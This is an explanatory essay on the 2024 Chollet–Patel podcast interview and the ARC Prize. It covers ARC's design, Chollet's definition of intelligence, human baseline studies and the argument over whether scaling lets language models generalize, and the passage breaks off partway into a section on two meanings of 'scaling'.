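# The 2024 Chollet–Patel interview on whether language models memorize or generalize

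## What was the interview about, and what is the ARC test?

On 11 June 2024, Dwarkesh Patel's interview show, the Dwarkesh Podcast, released a 94-minute conversation about whether large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind products like ChatGPT, can handle problems that are new to them. LLMs are neural networks that learn from very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. The main guest, François Chollet, was an AI researcher at Google and the creator of Keras, a popular software library for building neural networks. For years Chollet had said that making such networks bigger would continue to improve their results but would not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine as adaptable as a human mind. The second guest was Mike Knoop, a co-founder of Zapier, whose software automates routine office work by connecting other companies' programs. They came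 to launch a contest, with a little over a million dollars in prize money, for a program that could solve the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of small grid puzzles that Chollet published in 2019.

The episode's original title bluntly stated Chollet's conclusion. A music service's listing from the day of release, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Francois Chollet, Mike Knoop* (2024), gives the rest of the title as "LLMs won't lead to AGI - $1,000,000 Prize to find true solution". Patel's transcript is now titled *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, which is milder and closer to Chollet's evidence.

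Patel and Chollet talked alone for the first hour. They began with ARC and why LLMs did badly on it, then argued about whether skill is the same as intelligence, how much office work a machine could do without intelligence, and what kind of system might come next. Knoop joined for the last half hour to discuss the prize and what would count as a fair way to win it.

Before the interview, Patel had been asking people who were optimistic about LLMs why the models did so poorly on ARC. He found their explanations "somewhat contrived" and tried some of them out on Chollet. A few nights earlier, he had shown an ARC puzzle to friends at dinner, experienced machine learning researchers who had never heard of the test. They were sure an LLM could solve it, but when they gave ChatGPT a screenshot, it missed the pattern. Patel described his questions to Chollet as "socratic grilling" and said twice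 that he was playing devil's advocate. But at several points he also said "my claim is" and argued for it, so his arguments deserve to be judged on their merits, however much he believed them.

### The prize

Knoop funded the contest. He had given up an executive job at Zapier in 2022 to work on AI. When he went back to ARC, he expected scores to be climbing toward human level, as they had on other tests, but progress was slowing, he said in Sequoia Capital's *Zapier's Mike Knoop launches ARC Prize to Jumpstart New Ideas for AGI*, an interview from two weeks after the launch.

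On the podcast, Knoop laid out the terms of the prize. The first team whose program solved 85% of the hidden test puzzles would get $500,000. Knoop did not expect anyone to do this in 2024, so the organizers would pay out another $100,000 that year regardless, half for the top scores and half for the paper that best explained how its method worked. Entries would close in mid-November. The organizers would share the best ideas over the winter, then run the contest again each year until a team reached 85%.

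Teams had to put their solutions in the public domain to collect any prize money. Both founders disliked that the big AI companies had stopped publishing their methods. A day after the launch, ARC Prize (2024), the nonprofit behind the contest, wrote that if a company solved ARC in private, the money would stay on offer until someone reproduced the result openly.

In the same post, ARC Prize withdrew Knoop's on-air claim that 85% was the lower end of the human average, because the published human tests had used an easier batch of puzzles. It kept 85% as the target but conceded that the figure was "somewhat arbitrary".

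The limits on computing mattered more to the argument with Patel. Each entry could run for at most twelve hours on a single P100, an older graphics processor, with no internet connection. That allowed about seven minutes for each of the 100 puzzles. ARC Prize banned the internet to prevent cheating. The limit on computing followed from Chollet's definition of intelligence, which is how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. A program with unlimited time could try one candidate rule after another until something fit, which would not show intelligence in this sense.

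But these rules also excluded the models the interview was about. GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time, runs only on the company's servers, and Patel noted that the frontier models were about a thousand times bigger than the one with the best ARC score. He wanted a way to test whether scale alone could solve the puzzles. Chollet agreed that this was an open question, and ARC Prize soon added a second leaderboard, without prizes, where entrants could use any model.

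### How an ARC task works

An ARC task starts with a few demonstrations, 3.3 on average according to *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019). Each demonstration is a pair of colored grids, an input and its output. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns one into the other, then produce the right output for a new input. Grids range from a single cell to 30 by 30, with ten possible colors. People see the grids in color, while language models usually receive them as rows of digits.

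Here is an invented task, smaller than most real ones. A zero means an empty cell, and the other digits stand for colors.

```
Demonstration 1         Demonstration 2         Test

0 3 0     0 0 0         2 0 0     0 0 0         4 0 8
0 0 0  →  0 0 0         0 0 7  →  0 0 0         6 0 0  →  ?
0 0 5     0 3 5         0 0 0     2 0 7         0 0 0
```

In both demonstrations the colored cells drop to the bottom of the grid, as if they had weight. In the test grid, then, the 8 falls all the way down, the 6 falls one row, and the 4 comes to rest on top of the 6:

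```
0 0 0
4 0 0
6 0 8
```

The 4 makes this more than copying. Neither demonstration has two colored cells in the same column, so a cruder rule, "move every color to the bottom row", fits both. It fails on the test because the 4 and the 6 would have to occupy the same cell. Most people wouldn't notice the difficulty, since they know that a falling object stops when it lands on another. In his 2019 paper, Chollet warned that he did not expect the simplest program that fits the demonstrations to carry over reliably to the test.

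The test-taker must choose the size of the answer grid as well as fill it in, and the answer is correct only if the size and every cell are right. The 2019 rules allowed three tries per test grid, with no feedback except whether each try was right or wrong.

The falling blocks puzzle requires what Chollet, following developmental psychologists, calls core knowledge: the idea that objects hold together and bump into each other, counting up to about ten, simple geometry such as symmetry and rotation, and the idea that things can move toward a goal. On the podcast he said that any four- or five-year-old has this knowledge. The puzzles contain no words and require no recall of facts, so training on the whole internet should help a system little. Chollet also avoided generating most of the puzzles by computer. If one program had produced them all, a contestant could have worked out how it operated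 and skipped the reasoning.

### Why some of the puzzles are secret

ARC's creators keep two groups of puzzles hidden, one more strictly than the other. The counts below are from ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1*.

| Set | Tasks | Who has access | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training | 400 | Anyone | Practice |
| Public evaluation | 400 | Anyone | Unofficial scores |
| Semi-private evaluation | 100 | The organizers, plus company servers during a test | Testing closed models such as GPT-4o |
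| Private evaluation | 100 | The organizers and a few human testers | Scoring contest entries offline |

The public puzzles are nearly useless as evidence in a dispute about memorization. They are on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and Chollet told Patel that the big models train on GitHub. When a model solves one, an outsider can't tell whether it inferred the rule or reproduced an answer from its training data. A private puzzle removes that doubt. The semi-private set is a compromise, because testing a model like GPT-4o means sending the puzzles to the company that runs it, and their secrecy then depends partly on that company.

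The test puzzles can also leak through the people who build the system. An engineer who has studied them can write their logic into a program by hand, and the score then mostly measures the engineer's ability. In his 2019 paper, Chollet therefore asks for puzzles that neither the system nor its developer has seen. He calls success on such puzzles "developer-aware" generalization.

The gap between a model's public and hidden scores shows that public scores run high, but it doesn't reliably measure how much the model memorized. GPT-4o got 9% on the public evaluation set and 5% on the semi-private one, according to ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*, posted after the launch. The program that won the 2020 contest, which was not a language model, fell much further, from 39% to 17%. ARC Prize offered several possible reasons for the gap, including leaked answers, solvers tuned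 too closely to the public puzzles, and easier public puzzles, but could not say which was right.

Secrecy is also limited because it hides the particular puzzles but not the kind of puzzle. Chollet admitted that someone could generate hundreds of millions of ARC-like tasks, train a system on them, and count on some overlap with the hidden ones. "With enough scale, you can always cheat," he said. A good score on the private set therefore rules out recitation, but it doesn't show how much the system practiced on similar material.

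### Memorization and generalization

Much of the interview was about what these two words mean, and a couple of more technical terms come up along the way.

Pre-training is the long first stage of building an LLM, in which the model works through a huge body of text, predicting each next piece. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the model's weights, the billions of internal numbers that determine its output. In ordinary use in 2024, the weights then stayed fixed, even when the model responded to a new puzzle. The training distribution is the range of material that the training text came from, including how common each kind is. A request for a birthday poem falls well inside it. A puzzle with a rule that Chollet made up and never published should fall outside, though Patel observed that these models are trained on so much material that people have trouble telling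 whether an example is inside or outside.

Chollet used "memorization" much more broadly than its everyday sense of being able to repeat something word for word. In his launch statement, reported in The Decoder's *$1 million ARC Prize aims to refocus researchers on general AI research*, he described systems like GPT-4o as memorizing millions of patterns and applying them to new inputs. In this sense, as Chollet told Patel, a child who has learned to add has memorized a procedure, even though she can add numbers nobody has shown her.

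Chollet's 2019 paper defines generalization as the ability to handle situations that differ from those encountered before. The child doing sums has some of that ability too, so memorization and generalization overlap, at least as Chollet uses the words. Asking whether a model memorizes *or* generalizes therefore isn't very useful without saying how much generalization is meant, and the paper has a scale for this.

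Local generalization, at the low end, is the ability to handle new examples of a familiar task after seeing plenty of old ones. A program generalizes locally if it learns to tell cats from dogs from many labeled photographs and can then sort photographs it hasn't seen. Broad generalization is the ability to handle a whole family of related tasks, including situations the designers didn't foresee. Chollet's example is a household robot that can make a cup of coffee in a stranger's kitchen, and in 2019 he doubted that even the most advanced AI had reached this level. Extreme generalization is the ability to handle entirely new tasks, across an open-ended range of subjects, that share only abstract features with anything encountered before. The only examples he could give were humans and possibly other intelligent animals.

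Chollet built ARC to measure broad generalization. This is easy to miss, because his 2019 paper reserves the phrase "general intelligence" for extreme generalization, and because the organizers renamed the test ARC-AGI for the 2024 contest. (The newsletter essay *On the "ARC-AGI" $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* mentions the change disapprovingly.) By the 2019 paper's definitions, a perfect score would be evidence of flexibility within one family of puzzles. Chollet hoped that such a system could also do the other things people do, but he called this "highly speculative".

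### The scores at launch

When the interview came out, the best contest entry had scored about 34% on the private set, a record from 2023. It used a small language model that was trained further on each test puzzle before answering. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) gives the figure as 33%. GPT-4o, which was much larger and had no such extra training, scored 5% on the semi-private set. The two scores come from different puzzles and different rules, so they aren't a controlled comparison, but someone who thought only size mattered would have expected GPT-4o to score higher.

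Patel and Chollet both accepted that LLMs generalize to some degree. They disagreed about whether training ever larger models would bring LLMs closer to learning new things as people do, or would only give them more patterns to reapply.

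## Why did Chollet say language models memorize?

Chollet was making this argument long before ChatGPT. In May 2017 he posted *The limitations of deep learning* on the Keras blog, and much of what he told Patel seven years later is already in it. (Deep learning is the use of neural networks with many layers, LLMs included.) The argument has four steps:

1. A trained network is a curve fitted to data.
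2. Such a curve gives sensible answers only near that data.
3. The number of possible tasks is unlimited and the world keeps changing, so no training set covers everything a system will face.
4. More data therefore makes a network more skilled, but not more intelligent.

The first step in Chollet's argument mostly describes how language models work. Interpolation means drawing a smooth line through points on a graph and reading off the values in between. A neural network does the same with its billions of weights. Words can be plotted as points too. In 2013 a Google system called word2vec gave each word a position in space, and starting from "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" led close to "queen". *How I think about LLM prompt engineering*, Chollet's 2023 essay, treats word2vec as a toy version of an LLM. In his account, an LLM holds facts and millions of small procedures, such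 as one for rewriting a poem in Shakespeare's style, and a prompt works like a search query that picks one out. He added that this was "only a mental model".

The second step matters more. The 2025 edition of Chollet's textbook, *Deep Learning with Python*, has a good example. A network can learn to sort lists of five numbers, but it needs a huge number of examples, still makes mistakes, and needs retraining for lists of ten. A few lines of ordinary code can sort a list of any length. Because training works by small adjustments, a network's output has to change smoothly with its input, whereas sorting requires exact steps.

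But we can't infer what a network is unable to do from smoothness alone. In the same chapter Chollet concedes that a large enough curve can imitate a step-by-step program, much as a polynomial with enough terms can pass through any set of points. The limit is therefore on what training finds in practice, which is hard to predict from geometry. In his 2017 post, Chollet wrote that no amount of data would let a deep learning model read a product description and write the code for it, but language models now do this routinely.

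Chollet told Patel that a system trained on millions of tasks has still seen "zero percent" of the possible ones. He compared intelligence to finding a route across a video game map where some areas are unexplored and others have changed since the player last looked. If the map were complete and never changed, a player could memorize every route. He said evolution could hardwire the behavior of many insects because their surroundings are predictable enough.

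People have also seen zero percent of the possible tasks, yet they can handle new ones, so the number of tasks can't be the whole problem. Chollet explains this with what his textbook calls the kaleidoscope hypothesis, which holds that nothing is entirely without precedent and that new situations are mostly new arrangements of a fairly small number of familiar elements. On this view, a system can handle a task it hasn't seen if it has the elements and can rearrange them. The fourth step therefore depends on whether LLMs can rearrange what they have learned, and Chollet thought they were very bad at it.

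### Fetching and synthesis

Patel brought up a school math problem that LLMs could solve. In a class of 30 students, a fifth are 12 years old, a third are 13 and a tenth are 11. How many are some other age? Chollet replied that "reasoning" could mean two things here.

It could mean having a template in memory, recognizing that it fits, and putting in the new numbers. The template for this problem is to take each fraction of the total and subtract, so the answer is 30 − 6 − 10 − 3 = 11. Chollet was happy to call this reasoning if others wanted to, but his own name for it was program fetching. Or it could mean building a new procedure out of pieces of old ones when no template fits. He called this program synthesis and considered it far harder. ("Program" is a loose word here. Inside an LLM it means a pattern of numerical operations, with no lines of code.)

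In the puzzle from the previous section, colored cells fall to the bottom of the grid. A solver that already has a routine for falling objects can fetch it. In a variant, the cells slide toward whichever edge has a gray border, and any cell touching the border turns gray. Each part is familiar, but the combination probably isn't, so the solver has to build a new routine from the parts. A correct grid looks the same whether the solver fetched a routine or built one, so to tell which it did, we need to know what it had seen before.

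In *The missing rungs on the ladder to general AI* (2023), slides for a computer vision workshop, Chollet used addition to show the stages between the two:

| Stage | What the system has |
|---|---|
| Isolated facts | 2 + 2 = 4 and 2 + 3 = 5, stored separately |
| Organized knowledge | A list of answers to "2 plus something", a few of them wrong |
| General model | One procedure that adds any two numbers |
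| Synthesis | The ability to work out such a procedure from examples |
| Efficient synthesis | The ability to do so from very few examples |

Chollet placed LLMs mostly at the level of organized knowledge. He thought that fixing their known faults would bring them to the level of general models, but that getting from there to synthesis would take a "massive jump". The same slides describe abstraction as a spectrum, which is a little hard to reconcile with such a jump.

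### A formula for intelligence

The 2019 paper defines these ideas mathematically. Chollet starts from algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. A million zeros have low complexity because a very short program can print them. Chollet uses the same idea to measure how much of a solution a learner already has, by how much more code it would take to reach the full solution.

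Here is the formula with slightly simplified notation:

```
I = average over tasks of [ w × s × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E) ]
```

- **Scope** is the set of tasks in the average. For human-like intelligence, these are tasks that people can learn and care about.
- **s** is the level of skill that counts as solving a task, and **w** is how much we value reaching it.
- **C** is a curriculum, meaning one possible course of training that gets the learner to that level, and **p(C)** is its probability. The sum (Σ) leaves out courses that fail, so an unreliable learner scores lower.
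- **P**, for priors, is the share of the shortest solution that the learner has before training.
- **E**, for experience, is the share that training supplies. It counts only information that is relevant and still new to the learner, so a repeated lesson counts again if the learner missed it the first time.
- **GD**, generalization difficulty, is the share still missing from the learner's starting knowledge plus the shortest program that handles the training examples perfectly. (Chollet's prose describes it as the share that these explain, but his equation measures what they leave unexplained.)

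In a hypothetical task, the shortest solution is 100 bits long. Two learners each start with 10 of those bits. Practice examples supply another 40, and the last 50 concern situations that the examples don't show. The quick learner absorbs the examples in one pass, while the slow learner retains nothing useful until the sixth. After that, both solve the task equally well. The table below shows the scores if we set w and s to 1 and assume that training always succeeds. The third row is a program whose engineer wrote the whole solution into it in advance.

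| Learner | P | E | GD | GD / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Slow | 0.1 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Preprogrammed | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An ordinary test of skill would give all three the same score. This is what Chollet means when he says that developers can "buy" skill with built-in knowledge or training data. He points out that even a program that just looks up the most similar past situation could master a video game if it had enough recorded play.

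He uses the same reasoning to answer the complaint that critics of AI keep changing the standard for intelligence, for instance by deciding that chess isn't real thinking once a computer wins at it. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must be good at learning, but a chess program may use methods that are useless for anything else. For Chollet, the only skill that demonstrates intelligence is learning new tasks.

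The formula is more a guide for designing tests than something anyone can calculate, since there is no general method for finding the shortest program. An ARC score isn't a value of I, and Chollet admits that ARC doesn't measure the generalization difficulty of its puzzles. The formula also ignores computing time, which he lists only as a possible addition, so a brute-force search that learned from three examples could score very well on the formula. The contest's limits on computing fit the broader idea of efficiency in his textbook, where a player who has to check every possible chess move is "not very intelligent".

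*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, accepts efficient learning as one sign of intelligence but questions whether it covers everything people intuitively mean by the word. This isn't much of an objection, because Chollet had said himself that his definition wasn't the "one true" one.

Pre-training is a bigger problem for him. Suppose it leaves a model with general-purpose parts that let it learn a new task from three examples instead of three hundred. Experience (E) goes down, but the parts count as priors (P), so P goes up, and the score could rise or fall. Chollet writes that built-in strategies for learning are part of intelligence and shouldn't count against the learner, but he concedes in a footnote that the line between them and ordinary knowledge is subjective. So the definition leaves room for Patel's claim that pre-training makes a model more intelligent.

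### Two ways to find a program

Chollet's proposed remedy starts by comparing two ways a machine can learn. LLMs learn by gradient descent, in which the training software calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the error, then adjusts the weight slightly in that direction. This lets the software tune billions of weights without trying values at random. But gradient descent needs examples spread densely over the whole range of situations the model will face.

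Discrete program search starts with a list of basic operations, such as rotating a shape or changing its color, and tries combinations until one reproduces every demonstration. Two or three demonstrations can be enough. But a failed program usually gives no hint about which one to try next. According to Chollet's 2023 slides, the winner of the 2020 ARC contest tried combinations of up to four operations from a list of 142. That allows about 400 million four-step sequences, and a fifth step would raise that to nearly 58 billion.

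Each method is strong where the other is weak, so Chollet wanted to combine them. He had suggested a similar combination in *The future of deep learning*, a companion to his 2017 post. In the version he described to Patel, the outer structure is a program search. One neural network predicts the most promising next step, and another estimates whether a half-built program is worth continuing. Networks also supply common sense and some of the building blocks. He compared this to a mathematician who has a feel for the shape of a proof and then works through the steps. According to Chollet and colleagues, as of January 2025 nobody had tried the full version on ARC, in which specialized networks guide each choice in the search.

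Chollet also said that the language model with the best ARC score at the time, which trained further on each test puzzle, was doing a form of program synthesis. It had millions of building blocks and combined them in shallow ways, whereas a typical search program had 100 to 200 and combined them deeply. I think he concedes a lot here, because a model that trains on a test puzzle is still a curve and still learns by gradient descent. If it can synthesize programs at all, then the main obstacle is that an ordinary LLM's weights stay frozen while it answers, not that networks are curves, as the first two steps of his argument suggest.

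### Does failing ARC show that a model can't synthesize programs?

Patel suggested that the middle layers of a large network might already be doing program synthesis. "Possibly. Why not?" Chollet replied, but he said LLMs should then be able to do ARC, because the solution to each puzzle is a very simple program. This inference holds only if nothing else prevents LLMs from solving the puzzles.

LLMs might have trouble reading ARC's grids. Patel pointed out that people would struggle too if they saw the puzzles as strings of digits. Chollet replied that LLMs given extra training on some ARC tasks can solve small variations of them, so they can evidently read the format. That's decent evidence, though a model might still read an unfamiliar arrangement less well than one it was trained on.

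Language models might also find the rule but make a mistake while writing out the answer. ARC gives no credit for an almost correct grid, and a typical 9-by-10 grid has 90 cells. A model that knew the rule and got each cell right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would produce a perfect grid only about 40% of the time.

The best evidence for some other cause comes from the same model's results when it wrote code. GPT-4o scored 5% when it gave its answers directly. Chollet and colleagues report 43% on the same puzzles for a system by Ryan Greenblatt in which GPT-4o wrote thousands of Python programs per puzzle, and other software ran them and kept those that fit the demonstrations. The software could only choose among programs that GPT-4o had written or repaired, so GPT-4o must have produced working ones for many puzzles that weren't public, though Chollet could fairly say that the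 search took place outside the model. GPT-4o needed a great many attempts, which suggests that it wasn't very good at this and couldn't do it reliably in one try, but that is a much weaker conclusion than that it couldn't do it at all.

High scores are ambiguous too. Entries in the 2020 contest together solved 49% of the private puzzles, and all the successful ones used some kind of brute-force search. Chollet and his colleagues concluded that a large part of the test is of little use for measuring progress toward AGI.

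Chollet used to treat the question as more open. In his 2023 slides, he asked where LLMs' 5–10% scores on ARC came from. If the scores came from crude reasoning, he wrote, that reasoning might scale up toward generality. By the interview, he thought it "pretty obvious" that LLMs weren't synthesizing programs, and he cited their trouble with a simple letter-shifting cipher.

### Is the argument circular?

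Patel complained that Chollet was using different words for the same achievement. We say that a child who can solve any algebra problem has learned algebra, but Chollet would say that an LLM with the same ability had memorized it. And when LLMs deal with novelty, Patel said, "then you just call it interpolation." Chollet answered that interpolation can't handle every kind of novelty, because if it could, LLMs would already be AGI. But this argument assumes that LLMs only interpolate, which is the point in dispute. Patel agreed that LLMs weren't AGI, but thought they might just be too small.

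The charge that Chollet's view can't be tested applies best to his answer about Gemini 1.5, a Google model. Patel said that it had learned to translate a language with fewer than 200 speakers using a grammar book and a dictionary in its prompt. Chollet said he would assume that the model had found the necessary template in its training data. Perhaps it had, but he didn't say what the template was or how anyone could check. If he can explain any success by a template and any failure by the task being new, no result can count against him.

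His 2023 slides contain a version that avoids this, the hypothesis that an LLM's performance depends only on how familiar a task is, not on how complex it is. This leads to the risky prediction that LLMs should fail at simple tasks that are unfamiliar and succeed at complicated ones that are common. Testing it properly requires knowing what the model trained on, because in ordinary text the simple problems also tend to be the common ones. According to the same slides, GPT-4 got only 59% of three-digit multiplications right, but these are both harder and rarer than one-digit ones, so the figure doesn't help much. ARC's hidden puzzles are a better test, since they are simple and at least meant to be unfamiliar. Chollet also told Patel that he would change his mind if he saw many cases of a model adapting on the spot to tasks that were truly new to it.

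Chollet conceded a good deal over the hour. He said that people never do pure reasoning or pure memorization, and that most of what they learn in school is memorization. He agreed that interpolation can be creative. He answered "I think so" when Patel said that LLMs were on a spectrum and had covered the earliest part of it.

His explanation of why LLMs generalize at all matters more than these concessions. A model has a limited number of weights, so it has to compress what it learns, and it does this by expressing each new program in terms of pieces of programs it already has. This is very close to his own definition of synthesis. He still denied that an LLM could do the same after training, while answering a question, and his main evidence was ARC.

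## Why did Patel think larger models would generalize?

Patel's central claim was that pre-training larger models, known as scaling, makes them better at learning new things. He had already weighed the case for and against this in *Will scaling work?* (2023), an essay written as a debate between a Believer and a Skeptic. The Skeptic cites ARC as a test on which language models "aren't even in the running", so Patel knew about the problem before he met Chollet.

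Patel asked why larger models need fewer examples than smaller ones to pick up a pattern. Chollet agreed that they do and explained that a larger model has more reusable building blocks. But he said this helps only when the new pattern resembles something the model has already learned, and that the model would still fail on an ARC puzzle.

Patel also pointed to grade-school math, which GPT-2 couldn't do and GPT-4 could. Chollet attributed such gains more to training data than to size, and said GPT-4 had more skill than earlier models but "the same degree of generalization". OpenAI increased both size and data from one GPT model to the next, so comparing the models can't show which mattered. Patel replied that small models do badly even with the right data. Chollet agreed that bigger models pick up more general ways of reasoning, but he wouldn't call this intelligence.

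### Compression

Chollet had said that LLMs generalize because they have to compress what they learn, and Patel built on this. A model that must add any two three-digit numbers could store a table of 810,000 answers, or it could learn the method taught in school, which takes a few lines and also works for longer numbers. Under what Chollet called the minimum description length principle, the shortest program that fits the data tends to generalize best.

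Patel took the idea further, arguing that one program that serves many skills takes less room than a separate program for each, so training should favor increasingly general programs. This should eventually produce fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. Chollet agreed with much of this, but when Patel asked why programs should ever stop becoming more general, Chollet returned to his argument that a model is a curve and can only generalize locally. That is a weak answer, since he concedes in his own textbook that a large enough curve can imitate a program.

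The Skeptic in Patel's essay makes a better objection. Einstein was brilliant because he came up with relativity, and a student who learns the theory doesn't become equally brilliant. In the same way, the training process does the compressing, and the LLM is only the result. It could contain an excellent summary of human knowledge and still be bad at working out the rule behind something new.

Another problem is that if models generalize because they lack room to memorize their training data, a larger model should be under less pressure to generalize, unless its training data grows too. Yet Patel cited grokking, in which a network first memorizes its examples and later generalizes, as a sign that spare capacity helps. Neither man resolved this conflict. A later program called CompressARC supports the link between compression and generalization, but not the link between size and generalization.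 It looks for a compact description of one puzzle at a time, and ARC Prize reports that it solves roughly 20–34% of the original ARC tasks without pre-training.

### Comparing models with brains

Patel said that models had fewer than a trillion parameters, while a human brain has about 10 to 30 trillion synapses, the connections between its neurons. By what he called "naive math", models were at least ten times too small.

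If models are much smaller than brains, their failures don't prove that a brain-sized network would fail too. But the size comparison doesn't show that ten times more parameters would be enough, because a synapse and a parameter aren't equivalent. Synapses change as a person learns, while an LLM's weights stay fixed as it answers. Many synapses also serve movement and vision, which a text model doesn't need. The tenfold estimate could therefore be too high or too low.

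Parameter counts aren't a reliable guide to which of two language models is better. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon, with 180 billion. Dubach's *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* takes this example from Sara Hooker's paper *On the slow death of scaling*. The leading language model on ARC at the time of the interview had only 240 million parameters. In 2025 the Tiny Recursive Model, with about 7 million, scored around 45%, according to ARC Prize. That model is a small specialist, not a language model, so general intelligence might still require a huge network. But too few parameters can't explain GPT-4o's score of 5%.

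Patel also mentioned apes, which are a better comparison because their brains are smaller than ours but similar in basic design. In Patel's essay, the Believer cites the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who showed that the human brain has about as many neurons as one would expect in a primate brain of its size. Rodent brains, however, gain far fewer neurons as they get bigger. Greater size therefore helps if the design is right, and Patel and Chollet were arguing about whether LLMs have the right design.

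### Years of practice

Patel thought that people might not be such efficient learners either. He argued that you can't show a baby the axioms of set theory and expect it to know math, and that children need years of drills in algebra, then geometry, then calculus. Chollet agreed that people need stored knowledge to reason with, but added, "We have a memory, but we are not a memory."

LLMs get far more practice than students do, though. In Patel's essay, the Skeptic puts an LLM's training at the equivalent of 20,000 years of human input, over a thousand times as long as an 18-year education. The Believer replies that most of that input is irrelevant junk from shopping sites. People also start with what evolution has given them, which Chollet's formula would count as prior knowledge. The thousandfold gap therefore only roughly measures how much less efficient LLMs are, but school drills clearly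 don't make up the difference.

Patel suspected that people had also practiced for ARC without knowing it. A puzzle in which something bounces off a wall is easier for someone who has seen the video game Pong. He mentioned the Flynn effect, the rise in average scores on IQ-type tests over generations, as a sign that modern life trains people on such patterns. Chollet classed bouncing as core knowledge.

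He contrasted the best language model on ARC, which had trained on millions of generated puzzles, with a five-year-old who had never seen one and could "definitely do over 50%". This would be strong evidence if true, but he cited no tests of five-year-olds, and the studies discussed below tested only adults.

### How well do people do on ARC?

On Raven's Progressive Matrices, a standard test of visual patterns, some people miss questions that others find trivial, yet both groups have general intelligence. Patel inferred that fairly small changes can turn failure into success, and that LLMs might just be lower on the same scale.

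Chollet replied that differences in intelligence are mostly genetic. He argued that no amount of training data would turn a slow learner into Einstein, so AI needs a better architecture, not just more data. This doesn't quite follow. As Patel pointed out, genes might work partly by making a brain bigger. Average IQ scores have also risen too fast for genes to explain the increase, which is known as the Flynn effect.

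They also disagreed about how well people do on ARC. Chollet said that any smart person should get 90–95% and that average people had scored about 85%. The people tested came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Patel doubted that they were average and wanted to see someone replicate the result.

The 85% figure apparently comes from *Fast and flexible* (Johnson, Vong and colleagues, 2021). *Fast and flexible* tested 95 Mechanical Turk workers on ten puzzles each, with three attempts per puzzle, and their average score was 83.8%. The choice of puzzles was at least as big a problem as the choice of people, because all the puzzles came from a pool of 40 in the easier public training set, which excluded any with an answer grid larger than 15 by 15.

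Three months after the interview, some of the same researchers published a much larger study, which used all 800 public puzzles. LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024), in *H-ARC*, tested 1,729 Mechanical Turk workers. Most of them got five random puzzles from either the training set or the harder evaluation set, and about ten people tried each puzzle. Their average scores were:

| Attempts allowed | Training set | Evaluation set |
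|---|---|---|
| One | 59.9% | 47.8% |
| Two | 72.6% | 60.2% |
| Three | 76.2% | 64.2% |

About a quarter of the people in the evaluation group quit early. LeGris and colleagues estimated that the 64.2% would have been 55.9% if those people had failed every remaining puzzle, and 68.9% if they had solved them all. Even the higher figure is well below 85%.

Patel was right to ask about the sample, too. LeGris and colleagues say their averages describe internet workers paid at a certain rate, not humanity in general. The workers got $10 for taking part and at most another $1 for doing well, so some may not have tried very hard.

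A later study shows how much scores depend on who is tested. In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026) gave the same 75 training puzzles to two groups of adults under 36. Forty people recruited through a university job board and supervised by video call averaged about 90%. Another 220 Mechanical Turk workers averaged about 80%, even after the researchers dropped anyone who had solved ten or fewer puzzles. About 60% of these workers had at least a bachelor's degree, so they weren't a cross-section of the public either.

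On the average score, the evidence favors Patel. ARC Prize (2025) now lists 64.2% for the average person on the original ARC, though it kept 85% as the winning score for its next contest. Chollet was closer to right about what capable people can do. *ARC Prize 2024*, which he co-wrote, reports that two testers scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles, though two people are too few to generalize from. He was also right that the puzzles don't require unusual talent, since for 790 of the 800 puzzles, at least one of the roughly ten workers who tried the puzzle solved it. GPT-4o's 9% on the public evaluation set was far below any of these human averages.

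LeGris and colleagues also found wide variation among people, which Patel's argument depends on. On the evaluation set, 34% of people solved every puzzle they tried and 17% solved none. Each person had only five puzzles, so some of the zeros must be due to bad luck or boredom. Even so, failing a few ARC puzzles doesn't show that someone lacks general intelligence. But a model with a low score doesn't necessarily have a weaker form of the ability people have, because people and models may fail for different reasons.

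The study has some evidence on this, though it isn't strong. A second attempt raised people's scores by about a quarter, but raised the score of Greenblatt's GPT-4o system by only 9%. LeGris and colleagues concluded that people are better at learning from their mistakes. But the system chose its guesses by a vote among the programs it had written, and was never told that its first guess was wrong.

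### Slow starts and sudden saturation

Patel also argued from the history of other benchmarks. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, and MATH, a set of competition problems, were very hard for AI when they came out. A few years later both were saturated, with models scoring too high for the tests to be much use in comparing them. Scores had risen slowly as computing power grew, then quickly. Patel asked why ARC wouldn't follow the same pattern.

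He thought the sudden rise came from greater reliability. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and one mistake ruins the answer. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time will solve the problem about once in 1,250 tries. At 90% per step it succeeds about once in eight, and at 99% about four times in five. A model can therefore improve steadily at the steps for a long time while still almost never solving the whole problem.

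Chollet answered that models could pass the other tests by memorizing a limited set of reasoning patterns, so progress on those tests was little evidence about ARC. Beyond that, he said whether larger models would solve ARC was "an empirical question". He added that the best language model on ARC, which Patel had offered as an early sign of saturation, relied on training on each puzzle during the test as well as on scale.

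Chollet's explanation of why so few people had heard of ARC further weakens Patel's argument. He said that researchers take up benchmarks that are already fairly tractable. If so, the famous benchmarks were mostly tractable to begin with, and their record makes saturation look more inevitable than it is. A high score also doesn't show how a system achieved it. The Decoder later reported that AI companies were tuning their systems to ARC's particular logic.

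### Two meanings of "scaling"

People who say that scaling will lead to AGI can mean that pre-training alone is enough, given more computing power and data. They can also mean that pre-training gives a model useful representations (internal ways of encoding what it has learned) that other methods can build on.

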